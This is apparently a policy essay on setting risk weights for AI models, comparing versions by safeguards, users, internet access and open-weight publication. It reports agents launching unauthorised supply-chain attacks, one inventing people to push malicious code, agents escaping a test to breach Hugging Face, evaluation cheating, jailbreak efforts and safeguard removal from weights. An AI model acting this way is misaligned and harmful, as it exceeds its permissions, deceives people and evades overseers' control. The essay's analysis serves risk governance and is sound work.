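The cleanest comparison of this kind is about safeguards. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Both use the same underlying model and cost the same to use, so measuring training compute or charging a fee on sales would not distinguish between them.

Fable 5 has classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. When they flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic says that in the rest, Fable 5 performs about as well as Mythos 5.

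Most flagged sessions are probably harmless. If one session in 100,000 were malicious and the classifiers flagged 5% of all sessions, they would flag 5,000 sessions for each malicious one they caught. The classifiers therefore remove some of the model's benefits along with its dangers, but a risk weight would reflect only the reduced danger. Anthropic says it set the classifiers cautiously and hopes to narrow them.

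Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's tests of offensive hacking with the classifiers on, although with them off it was the most capable model at cyber tasks that Anthropic had evaluated, according to its system card (the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model). Fable 5 also complied with none of the single harmful requests sent by an outside partner, some of which used 30 publicly known jailbreaks, or techniques for getting past safeguards. More than 1,000 hours of testing under a public reward scheme produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many requests. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards one in a short trial.

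Fable 5's cyber weight should be above zero, although these results, taken literally, would set it at zero and require no permits for that risk. A safeguard that stopped all 300 attempts in a test might still let through up to 1% of attempts in the long run. Anthropic's hacking tests also didn't include attempts to evade the safeguards, and they ran in a mode that refused flagged requests, whereas Opus 4.8 answers those requests for real customers. The company thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak. It hopes to make them slow and difficult enough to catch in time, and keeps all traffic for 30 days to help detect them.

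The tests show a very large difference between the two versions when an ordinary user asks directly for help with an attack, but not how large the difference is for a patient expert, the person a regulator would worry about most.

### Who gets which version

Trusted access is a programme that gives vetted users a version of a model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's plans in June 2026 had separate arrangements for cybersecurity and biology:

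| Version | Cyber safeguards | Biology and chemistry safeguards | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | On | On | The public |
| Mythos 5 for cyber defence | Lifted | On | Selected defenders and infrastructure providers |
| Planned biology version | On | Lifted | A small number of life scientists |

For any given user, Fable 5 is the least dangerous of the three. Of the other two, one offers more help with hacking and the other more help with biology, so a regulator can rank them only by deciding how to weigh cyber harm against biological harm. Suppose officials think lifting the cyber safeguards adds 3 points of expected harm and lifting the biology safeguards adds 2. If a new minister considers biological attacks twice as serious as they did, the 2 becomes 4 and the order reverses, although neither version has changed.

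Anthropic kept the same structure for the 5.1 versions in September 2026. Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* quotes the company describing them as the same model "with different levels of safeguards". TechSpot reports that Mythos 5.1 is for approved organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences, and tbreak reports that only a set of American organisations could use it at first. A hospital in Leeds and one in Boston could therefore have had different versions of the same model even if they planned to use it in the same way.

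Vetting makes the comparison harder still, because the version with fewer safeguards goes to people who are less likely to misuse it. For example, if 10 million people used the public version, one in 100,000 of them wanted to do serious harm, and the safeguards stopped 99% of those who tried, we would expect one person to get through. If 1,000 vetted people used the other version with no safeguards, and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous despite the vetting, the expected number would be 0.1.

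In this example, the public version has ten times the total expected harm of the vetted version, but the vetted version has 1,000 times the expected harm per user. A scheme that weighted whole models would charge more for the public version, while one that weighted each use would charge more for the vetted version, and both would be measuring the risk correctly.

### Two OpenAI models, ranked both ways

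To compare models, a tester has to hold the safeguards and the task constant. AISI did this in a test described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI gave three OpenAI models the same security task inside a simulated internet and switched off the classifiers that would normally block hacking. It then counted how often each model launched a supply-chain attack on software outside the task's scope. A supply-chain attack tampers with code that other people's programs rely on.

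GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra, the newest of the three, in 29.2%. Astra's rate was about 4.6 times Sol's, but that ratio could be quite uncertain. If each model had 48 runs, for instance, the percentages would correspond to 14 attacks for Astra and 3 for Sol, and the standard 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 1.4 to 15.

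Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. A firm "no" might have led to fewer attacks. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. AISI considers the main limitation that a model may behave differently when it detects signs of a simulation.

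OpenAI's own tests put the two models in the opposite order. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, reports that, by OpenAI's count, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic browsing and office work. Both sets of results could be accurate if Astra stays within bounds in most situations but goes further than Sol in the few where it does not. A regulator setting one weight for each model would have to choose which test to believe, and OpenAI would have an interest in that choice.

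Differences in skill also depend on the test. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the later GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the totals as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The network had automated protection but no human defenders, and a setup error let the models start further inside than AISI intended.

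If one model always passes a test and another always fails it, their success rates have no finite ratio. A harder test can show no difference between them, because both fail it. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, used real software and hardware. Astra did better than Sol on the easy, medium and hard challenges, but neither solved any in the top category.

Models with equal scores can also differ in cost. Both versions of Astra succeeded every time at Zero Energy, but a typical success cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. An attacker with $10,000 could afford about 59 attempts with the newer version and 23 with the older one.

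Models differ much less in routine rule-breaking. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers tests that models could pass by taking shortcuts the rules did not allow. The Decoder lists the cheating rates for five models, from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, a factor of 1.8. GPT-5.5 carried out none of the supply-chain attacks in the September simulation, but it cheated in 11.4% of runs here, close to Sol's 12.6%. A low rate of one kind of misconduct is therefore weak evidence about another.

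### Novices at the laboratory bench

The best evidence about users comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience to work alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together modelled how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. It assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

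Four of the 77 people with AI finished the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% range of 0.24 to 2.62. On this measure alone, AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculated afterwards that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Other measures favoured AI slightly. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 69% of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the group without AI. The researchers also pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI would multiply success at a typical task by 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

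AI made a much larger difference to work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a range from 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets of tasks with expert scores. Almost 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

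A regulator who based a weight on Zhang's tasks would estimate almost three times as much help for novices as one who used the pooled laboratory result. Hong and colleagues suggest that one reason for such gaps is that beginners may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Laboratory work also depends on practical skills that people learn by watching. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

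### Skilled and well-resourced users

Anthropic's concern about Mythos 5 is mainly that, without safeguards, it "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", as its system card puts it. At the lower of the company's two levels of ability, CB-1, a model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. At CB-2, it could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 at CB-1 but found the decision much less clear than for earlier models. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

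Comparing this judgement with the novice trial does not show that AI helps experts much more than beginners. The trial mostly used models from the first half of 2025, about a year older than Mythos 5, so the improvement in the models could explain the difference by itself. The trial also measured success rates, while Anthropic's statement is a judgement based on many tests. In an outside review of the later decision on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR notes that the newest automated test it knows of for CB-2 first appeared with Opus 4.8 in May 2026, about three months before the release of Mythos 5.1.

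To separate the effect of skill, researchers would need to compare four groups: novices and experts, each with and without a given model. The available studies cover only parts of this comparison. Hong and colleagues tested whether people with more biology experience gained more from AI when growing cells, and found no sign that they did. But most participants were beginners, and 84% scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of experience. The experts in Zhang's study did not use AI.

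In a planning exercise summarised by jc-aiwiki, teams of general biologists who used Mythos 5 outperformed teams of specialists. This suggests that the model can make up for some missing expertise in planning, but it doesn't show how much the model would help specialists.

Even with a complete study, a regulator would still have to convert success rates into expected harm. Suppose a model doubles a novice's chance of causing a disaster from one in a million to two in a million, and 1,000 novices try. The expected number of disasters rises by 0.001. If the same model raises a single state laboratory's chance from 20% to 30%, the expected number rises by 0.1, which is 100 times as much, even though the laboratory's chance grew by only half while each novice's doubled. How much weight to give the laboratory case depends heavily on whether such a laboratory would have access to the model. Anthropic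 takes that possibility seriously, citing an American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, partly because sophisticated users can make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

### Tests with a live internet connection

The same model can also be much more dangerous in one setting than in another. In July 2026 AISI ran its hacking challenge 122 times on simulated networks, using seven models. It gave the models access to the real internet to download tools, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions that models took against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs.

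Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and Sol took the other two, both in a single run. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%). The five other models stayed within bounds in all 44 of their runs. This gap is larger than the one between Astra and Sol in the September simulation, but the evidence for it is weaker. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, meaning a copy of the model working by itself over many steps. Agents in later runs also found and reused accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left online, so the runs were not independent.

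In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to argue for it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The outcome might have been different in a project with a careless reviewer.

Several features of the setting contributed to the behaviour. In some runs, the instructions wrongly implied that the challenge could not be solved within the permitted systems. OpenAI points out that nobody had told the agents what they were allowed to do with the internet. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found the behaviour "entirely unsurprising" given the open connection and the missing classifiers. The setting does not fully explain the behaviour, because AISI reports that some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

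AISI did not repeat these runs offline, so they don't measure how many times more dangerous an internet connection makes a model. Direct attacks on outside systems clearly depend on a connection, though, since an agent with no working route to the internet cannot submit code to a real project.

Anthropic had earlier run its own tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people want, and rated Mythos 5's level of misconduct as low and similar to Opus 4.8's. It expected Fable 5 to be similar because the underlying model is the same. A regulator relying on that assessment in June would have had little reason to expect what happened in July.

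Anthropic also reports four cases from its own testing in which Claude models acted on the open internet during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. Someone had connected the test to the internet by mistake, although the instructions described it as offline. Anthropic then searched its transcripts, used Claude to review 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious. Four in 9.2 million is about one in 2.3 million, whereas Mythos 5 went out of bounds in one of every five AISI runs. The tasks and the definition of an incident differ, so these rates are not directly comparable, but they illustrate how much a rate depends on which situations the tester counts.

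### A breach from inside the developer

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that autonomous AI agents had broken into its systems. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had escaped from one of its internal cybersecurity tests, according to Help Net Security. AISI had given its agents the connection, so they did not need to escape.

The Hugging Face breach didn't involve a customer, so a rule that rated the risk of models by how they were released or how many users they had would have put a model in internal testing in the safest class.

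OpenAI now distinguishes two ways in which Astra could cause severe cyber harm. Malicious people could use it, or the model could take unauthorised action by itself, and the company says it needs safeguards against both during development as well as before release. Some measures reduce only one of these risks. Vetting customers makes malicious use less likely, while a secure test environment makes an agent less likely to escape from a test. Classifiers that detect hacking may reduce both risks, since AISI notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards are also designed to block attacks that no user requested. Developers often switch these classifiers off in tests to find out what a model can do, so the most hazardous tests may have the fewest protections.

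### Changing one feature at a time

In a much larger experiment, *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of settings using 11 scenarios in which a model could act against its users' wishes, for example by hiding a message that recommended shutting it down. The researchers independently varied 12 features of each scenario, including whether the model had a goal of its own and whether its instructions warned against misconduct. They collected more than 600,000 results from 23 models.

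Their statistical model works with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

odds of misconduct = exp(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)

Here b depends on the model and the scenario, and each c is the effect of one feature. The effects add inside the exponential, so each one multiplies the odds. AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, which summarises the study, reports that giving a model a goal, or making its goals conflict with those of the people in the scenario, changed the rate of misconduct by a factor of about 1.5.

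Of all the evidence, this looks most like a risk weight. If four features each multiplied the odds of misconduct by 1.5, together they would multiply them by about 5. But the effect on the rate of misconduct would depend on the starting rate: 1% would rise to about 5%, and 50% to about 84%. The same four features would therefore justify a weight of about 5 for a well-behaved model and less than 2 for a badly behaved one.

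Järviniemi and colleagues report only relative effects and do not claim to know the starting rate of misconduct. Their first scenarios typically produced none, so they changed the scenarios until some appeared, which makes the absolute rates a poor guide to ordinary use. The misconduct was often fairly mild. Models also differed in how strongly they responded, and there was some evidence that goal conflicts had more effect on the more capable ones. The weight given to a goal conflict might therefore need to change with each new model.

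According to AISI, raising the limit on how much compute an agent may use in a test changes its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. A model that looks harmless when tested with a low limit may therefore be harmful when used by someone with more compute.

### Small ratios that don't stay still

The finite ratios in these studies are often modest. The pooled estimate for novices in the laboratory is 1.4, cheating rates differ by a factor of 1.8, and Mythos 5 and Sol differ by a factor of about 7 in AISI's July runs. Someone who favours counting plain compute could fairly argue that air pollution markets have worked despite larger differences, such as the 50-fold gap that Muller and Mendelsohn found for sulphur dioxide.

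However, the differences in AI can multiply. If safeguards, users and settings each changed expected harm by a factor of 5, and the effects were independent, the safest and most dangerous combinations would differ by a factor of 125. The list of ratios also leaves out some of the largest differences, because a ratio can't be calculated when the lower figure is zero, as it was for Fable 5 with its classifiers on and for Sol at Zero Energy.

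The ratios are also much less stable than those for sulphur. People dispute the sulphur figures, but changing the test does not make a power station near New York cleaner than one in rural Oregon. By contrast, Astra is worse than Sol in AISI's simulation and better in OpenAI's. None of the studies measured harm itself, so a regulator would also need to know how an attack in a simulation, or a step completed in a laboratory, translates into real-world damage.

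Safeguards come closest to providing a usable weight. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, and nobody seriously doubts that the version with weaker safeguards is more dangerous in the hands of a given hacker. Cyber risk could therefore be split into two broad bands, one for versions with strong safeguards and one for versions without. Biology would need its own bands, and both sets would have to account for who had access. With three kinds of user, three settings, two safeguard bands and two kinds of harm, a single model would need 36 weights. Testers have measured only a handful of these combinations for any model.

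Some of the findings would be easier to turn into conditions than into numerical weights. After its incident, AISI decided that testers must justify internet access for each evaluation, and it began building monitoring that can block an agent during a test. A regulator could require the same of every developer without estimating how many times safer it makes them.

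## How public release and time change the risk of the same model

Rules about internet access and monitoring work only while somebody controls the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control, because anyone can then run a copy on their own computers. Publication doesn't change the model or its training compute, but it may greatly change the expected harm, which may go on changing for years.

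### What the developer can no longer do

A developer that offers a model only as an online service can watch for misuse, close accounts, improve the safeguards when someone gets round them and, as a last resort, withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, explains that developers permanently lose these options once they publish the weights. Other people can then copy, share and modify the model, and run it where nobody can monitor them. Research generally finds that people who have the weights can often easily undo the safeguards trained into a model. AISI concludes that publishing a model with dangerous capabilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

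Someone who downloads a model's weights doesn't have to remove the developer's classifiers, because those run on the developer's servers and aren't part of the download. If Anthropic published the weights of Fable 5, everyone could have the capabilities it now reserves for the vetted users of Mythos 5.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for publishing its models, set out a risk policy dated December 2026 under which it would assess a model's downloadable weights and its online service separately, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). It would test any model it might publish without the service's safeguards. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) notes that approval for the service would not authorise publication of the weights. It is unclear whether the policy still applies,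 because it was no longer on DeepSeek's website a day later, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). But a regulator that used risk weights would likewise have to give the same model one risk weight as a service and another as a download.

### Testing what an attacker could make

OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025, when it published two models called gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company tried to make the larger model as dangerous as it could before releasing it. For biology, OpenAI trained the model on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained it to solve hacking puzzles.

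The result was still less capable in both fields than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below the "High" danger level in its risk policy. Compared with other open-weight models, it may have been slightly better at biology, but OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most biology tests, a model that was already downloadable scored about as well. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

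OpenAI had a stake in the answer, though it had better training tools than almost any attacker. A more lasting limitation is that it could only use the methods of 2025, and anyone who still has the weights can try again with later ones.

The newest tests cover much stronger models. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai published in June 2026, as probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. The model refused most of the openly malicious requests about hacking. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved turning a software flaw into a working attack and had no malicious wording. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

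CAISI left GLM-5.2's built-in safeguards in place, so its results show how much help someone could get just by asking. CAISI describes these results as a lower bound, since a determined attacker could remove the safeguards first. A risk weight should therefore give little credit to refusals and depend more on how well the model performs when it doesn't refuse.

GLM-5.2 was well behind the best closed models on that measure. One of CAISI's tests uses 41 flaws in Chrome and measures how far a model gets towards a full attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Claude Mythos Preview. Kimi K3, a later model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did better than GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American evaluation, but was still far behind the leading American models. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop attacks.

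### How far open models lag behind

Several organisations have estimated how long open-weight models take to match closed models. The broadest measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that since January the best open models had lagged behind closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects its earlier and later estimates.

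| Source and date | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. The upper figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. In one of these, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. It had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025,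 so the lag appeared to be shrinking, but Epoch's October figure makes that trend less certain.

The number of months one model lags behind another is also a poor guide to how much less dangerous it is. Mythos Preview appeared only two months before GLM-5.2, but scored almost three times as high on the Chrome test. AISI says that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen, and that it cannot predict from its own results whether open models will repeat them. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. If GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind closed models, it matched those of January or February, before those jumps.

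Training compute gives little warning of these changes in risk. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 (2023) took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and gives its first version a capability score of 126. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, scored 148 with little more than a quarter of that compute. Epoch AI also estimates that Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and the larger gpt-oss model each took between 4.2 × 10²⁴ and 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, below the 10²⁵ threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

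### Why an old model's risk keeps changing

What people can do with a published model can change after its release, even though the file stays the same. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from further training. Few attackers have the skills and computers Z.ai used, but anyone with enough of both could try to improve a published model in the same way, and neither the original developer nor a regulator would necessarily find out.

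Running a model may also get cheaper. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips, which most home users would have to rent. But according to Epoch AI, models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the performance of the best models within a year. Some open models are already cheap to use. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore afford about 45 times as many attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

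Better defences can lower the risk from a model after its release. Once a company has repaired a flaw in its software, no model can exploit that flaw in the repaired version. But a fix can briefly help attackers if it becomes public before users receive it. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used such fixes for the Firefox browser to build working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. If Firefox's makers shortened the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it to users, they would reduce the danger from every copy of GLM-5.3, including copies that nobody knows about.

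AISI values the lag between closed and open models because it gives defenders time to prepare. Suppose hospitals need six months to fix the weaknesses a new closed model reveals. If an equally capable open model is released eight months after the closed one, the hospitals finish in time, but if it is released after four, they are exposed for two months. The same open model would therefore be more dangerous if its developer published it earlier.

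A model's risk can also fall when better models replace it. Few criminals would bother with gpt-oss if they could download a stronger model for free. Carbon dioxide is different, because a tonne already in the air keeps warming the planet after someone emits another.

### What a one-year permit would cover

A permit scheme can work even when what is released cannot be recalled. A power station surrenders a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide it emits and pays nothing more, although the warming continues long afterwards. That warming is fairly predictable, so a government can allow for it when it sets the cap. The company could also pay someone to remove a different tonne from the air, whereas deleting one AI model does not cancel the effect of publishing another.

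For a published model, let h₁ be the expected harm in the first year, h₂ in the second, and so on until year T, when the model no longer matters. The total is

H = h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T

A company that runs a model only as a service can end this sum at any time by switching the model off, but it cannot control T once it has published the weights.

Suppose a regulator prices a one-year permit based on a first-year harm of 10. If defenders adapt quickly and the harm falls to 4 in the second year, 1 in the third and nothing afterwards, the total is 15 and the permit covers two-thirds of it. If attackers build better tools and the harm in the next three years is 20, 15 and 5, the total is 50 and the permit covers a fifth. The regulator would have to set the price before knowing which would happen.

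Charging developers every year would not solve the problem, because a developer that stopped paying could not withdraw its model. The developer might also go bankrupt while people were still using the model, and those holding copies would be hard to find. The regulator could demand a large deposit before publication and return it gradually if the harm stayed low, but only rich companies could afford that.

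A one-year permit could make more sense as a waiting period, in which the developer offers the model as a service before anyone decides whether to publish it. Suppose publishing would bring benefits of 6 a year for three years, with a 10% chance that the model is dangerous and does harm of 100. Publishing immediately has an expected value of 18 − 10, or 8. If a year of harmless service would reveal for certain whether the model was dangerous, the developer could give up the first year's benefits and publish only if the model was safe, for an expected value of 0.9 × 12, or 10.8. Waiting is better, even though publishing immediately is also worthwhile. But if the benefits were 10 a year, publishing immediately would be worth 20 and waiting only 18.

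A year of service would not reveal everything, partly because the safeguards would be on. Waiting is also much less useful if another company publishes an equally capable model four months later.

DeepSeek's policy accounts for time without setting a fixed period. As 观察者网 describes it, DeepSeek would compare each model with existing ones in cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. If the model was weaker than the best open-weight model in an area, DeepSeek could release it after a routine assessment. A model that matched or beat the best open-weight model but not the best model overall would need a closer analysis of whether it crossed any of the company's red lines. DeepSeek could not release a model that matched the overall leaders unless it had documented an ample margin of safety.

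A model could therefore move from the strictest class to the most lenient without changing, because other models had overtaken it. This matches how a model's risk falls when better models appear. But one careless release by another company could also lower the requirements for every later model, even if defences had not improved.

### Copies that no permit records

Other people can gain a model's capabilities even if the developer never releases it. Stealing a model's weights leaves both the thief and the developer with the model, whereas stealing a carbon permit leaves its owner with one fewer. The thief used no training compute, so no permit changes hands and the permit accounts still balance. For the same reason, eᵢ for the stolen copy is zero, and the sum for total damage omits it. Yet the thief has no reason to run the classifiers that may have justified the developer's low risk weight.

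Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A company can ask a strong model a very large number of questions and train its own model on the answers. The copy is usually worse than the original but can cost far less to make. Suppose a developer used 500 permits to train a model and a rival used 20 to distil it. Judged by permits alone, the rival's model would be one twenty-fifth as dangerous. If it could do half as much harm, the permit count would understate its danger by a factor of 12.5.

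It is uncertain how much of the open-weight models' ability comes from distillation. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so far behind in developing cyberattacks. That would make sense if a distilled model learned mainly what was in the original model's answers, because American developers block many answers about hacking. Their safeguards would then be slowing the spread of dangerous skills as well as limiting their own customers. Anthropic also uses classifiers to look for attempts to copy its models, but someone copying a model could spread the questions across many accounts and make them look like ordinary use.

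*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that controls on nuclear weapons work because a bomb needs scarce plutonium or enriched uranium, whereas people can copy a trained model or a technical idea without limit. Chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium, but smugglers have moved large numbers of them. If open models that follow closely behind the leaders are good enough for most purposes, limiting a few leading companies achieves less.

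Running a large model for many users still takes a lot of hardware, so chip controls are not useless. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers have lost control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. A limit on chips could reduce how many copies of a model an attacker runs at once, but it would do much less against someone who needs a single good answer.

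### The case for publishing

The case for openness starts with access to the best tools. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A technology executive quoted in Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* says Hugging Face turned to open models because it could not get access to closed ones that were capable enough. A programme that vets its users can exclude people who urgently need help and may have no time to apply.

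Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web quotes a critic, Papadatos, who considers this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He says a hospital can't change its methods in a week the way a ransomware gang can. Both could be right about different defenders. A software company that can repair its own code within hours gains much more from a free model than a hospital with old equipment and two technicians.

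Publication also lets outsiders check a model without asking permission. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, but to test the American models' capabilities it needed versions with some safeguards switched off, which the public cannot get. AISI researchers use open weights for some of their safety work. Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation tells Cybernews that everyone can see the flaws in an open model, but that this also allows people to fix them. This is a good argument when it comes to ordinary users, who will want the corrected version, but a weaker one for misuse, since an attacker can keep the old version.

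Another argument for open models is political. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* says they can prevent top-down government interference with access to information. They also make customers less dependent on a few companies. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to anyone, and can rely on it because no supplier can alter or discontinue it. Open models can also save a lot of money. Cybernews reports that the bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% after moving 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models. A permit price high enough to deter publication would also sacrifice these benefits, most of which go to people other than the developer.

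Finally, publishing a model adds little risk if people can already download an equally capable one. OpenAI could make that argument for gpt-oss in 2025 because it had tested other downloadable models and found that they already scored about as well on most of the biology tests. A developer with a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview could not have made it in the summer of 2026, when the best downloadable model scored less than half as high as Mythos Preview on CAISI's Chrome test.

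## Whether the risks of separate models add up

If OpenAI was right to compare gpt-oss with other downloadable models, a model's risk depends partly on what other developers have released. This complicates dividing a risk budget among developers, which assumes that their shares add up to the total. *CENTRY* makes the same assumption when it divides a budget within one AI system.

Carbon budgets can rely on it too, since a tonne adds about the same warming whatever other firms emit. For AI, let v(S) be the percentage points of risk that a set of models S adds to a world with none of them. The risks of two models, A and B, add up if

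v(A and B) = v(A) + v(B)

The equation fails if one model can replace the other, or if each makes the other more dangerous.

### Two models that can replace each other

Suppose an attacker has a 4% chance of success with model A, model B or both, and no chance with neither. Each model adds 4 percentage points of risk if the other is unavailable, and none if the other is available. Adding the first pair of figures gives 8 points and adding the second gives zero, but the two models together add 4. Each developer could honestly report that its model adds no risk if the other is already available, even though the attacker would have no chance without the two models.

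Two AI models may be worse substitutes for each other than they look. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a review from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), names three conditions that must hold if weakening one model's safeguards is to leave the risk of misuse unchanged. Attackers must know about the risky model that is already available, they must be able to switch to it easily, and using both models must give them no extra help. The review calls the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. For example, an attacker may simply use the most famous model. If there is a one in four chance that the attacker would only ever try B, then A alone creates a 3% risk and B adds 1 percentage point, whereas it would add nothing if the two models were perfect substitutes.

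The harm from accidents, by contrast, depends on how many people use a model. Suppose a chatbot with weak safeguards gives disastrous health advice to one user in a million. With 10 million users, it harms about 10 people. If a rival with 100 million users adopts equally weak safeguards, it harms about 100 more. The smaller chatbot does nothing to reduce that number, so the risks add up, to about 110 people harmed in total.

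### Splitting the overlap

The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, is a way of dividing a total so that the shares always sum correctly. It takes every order in which the models could have arrived, notes how much each model adds on arrival, and averages the results. For the 4% example, A's share is

½ × v(A) + ½ × [v(A and B) − v(B)] = ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2

B's share is also 2, so the two sum to 4. The method also works when the models are unequal. If B gave the attacker a 6% chance whether or not the attacker also had A, then A's share would still be 2 and B's would be 4.

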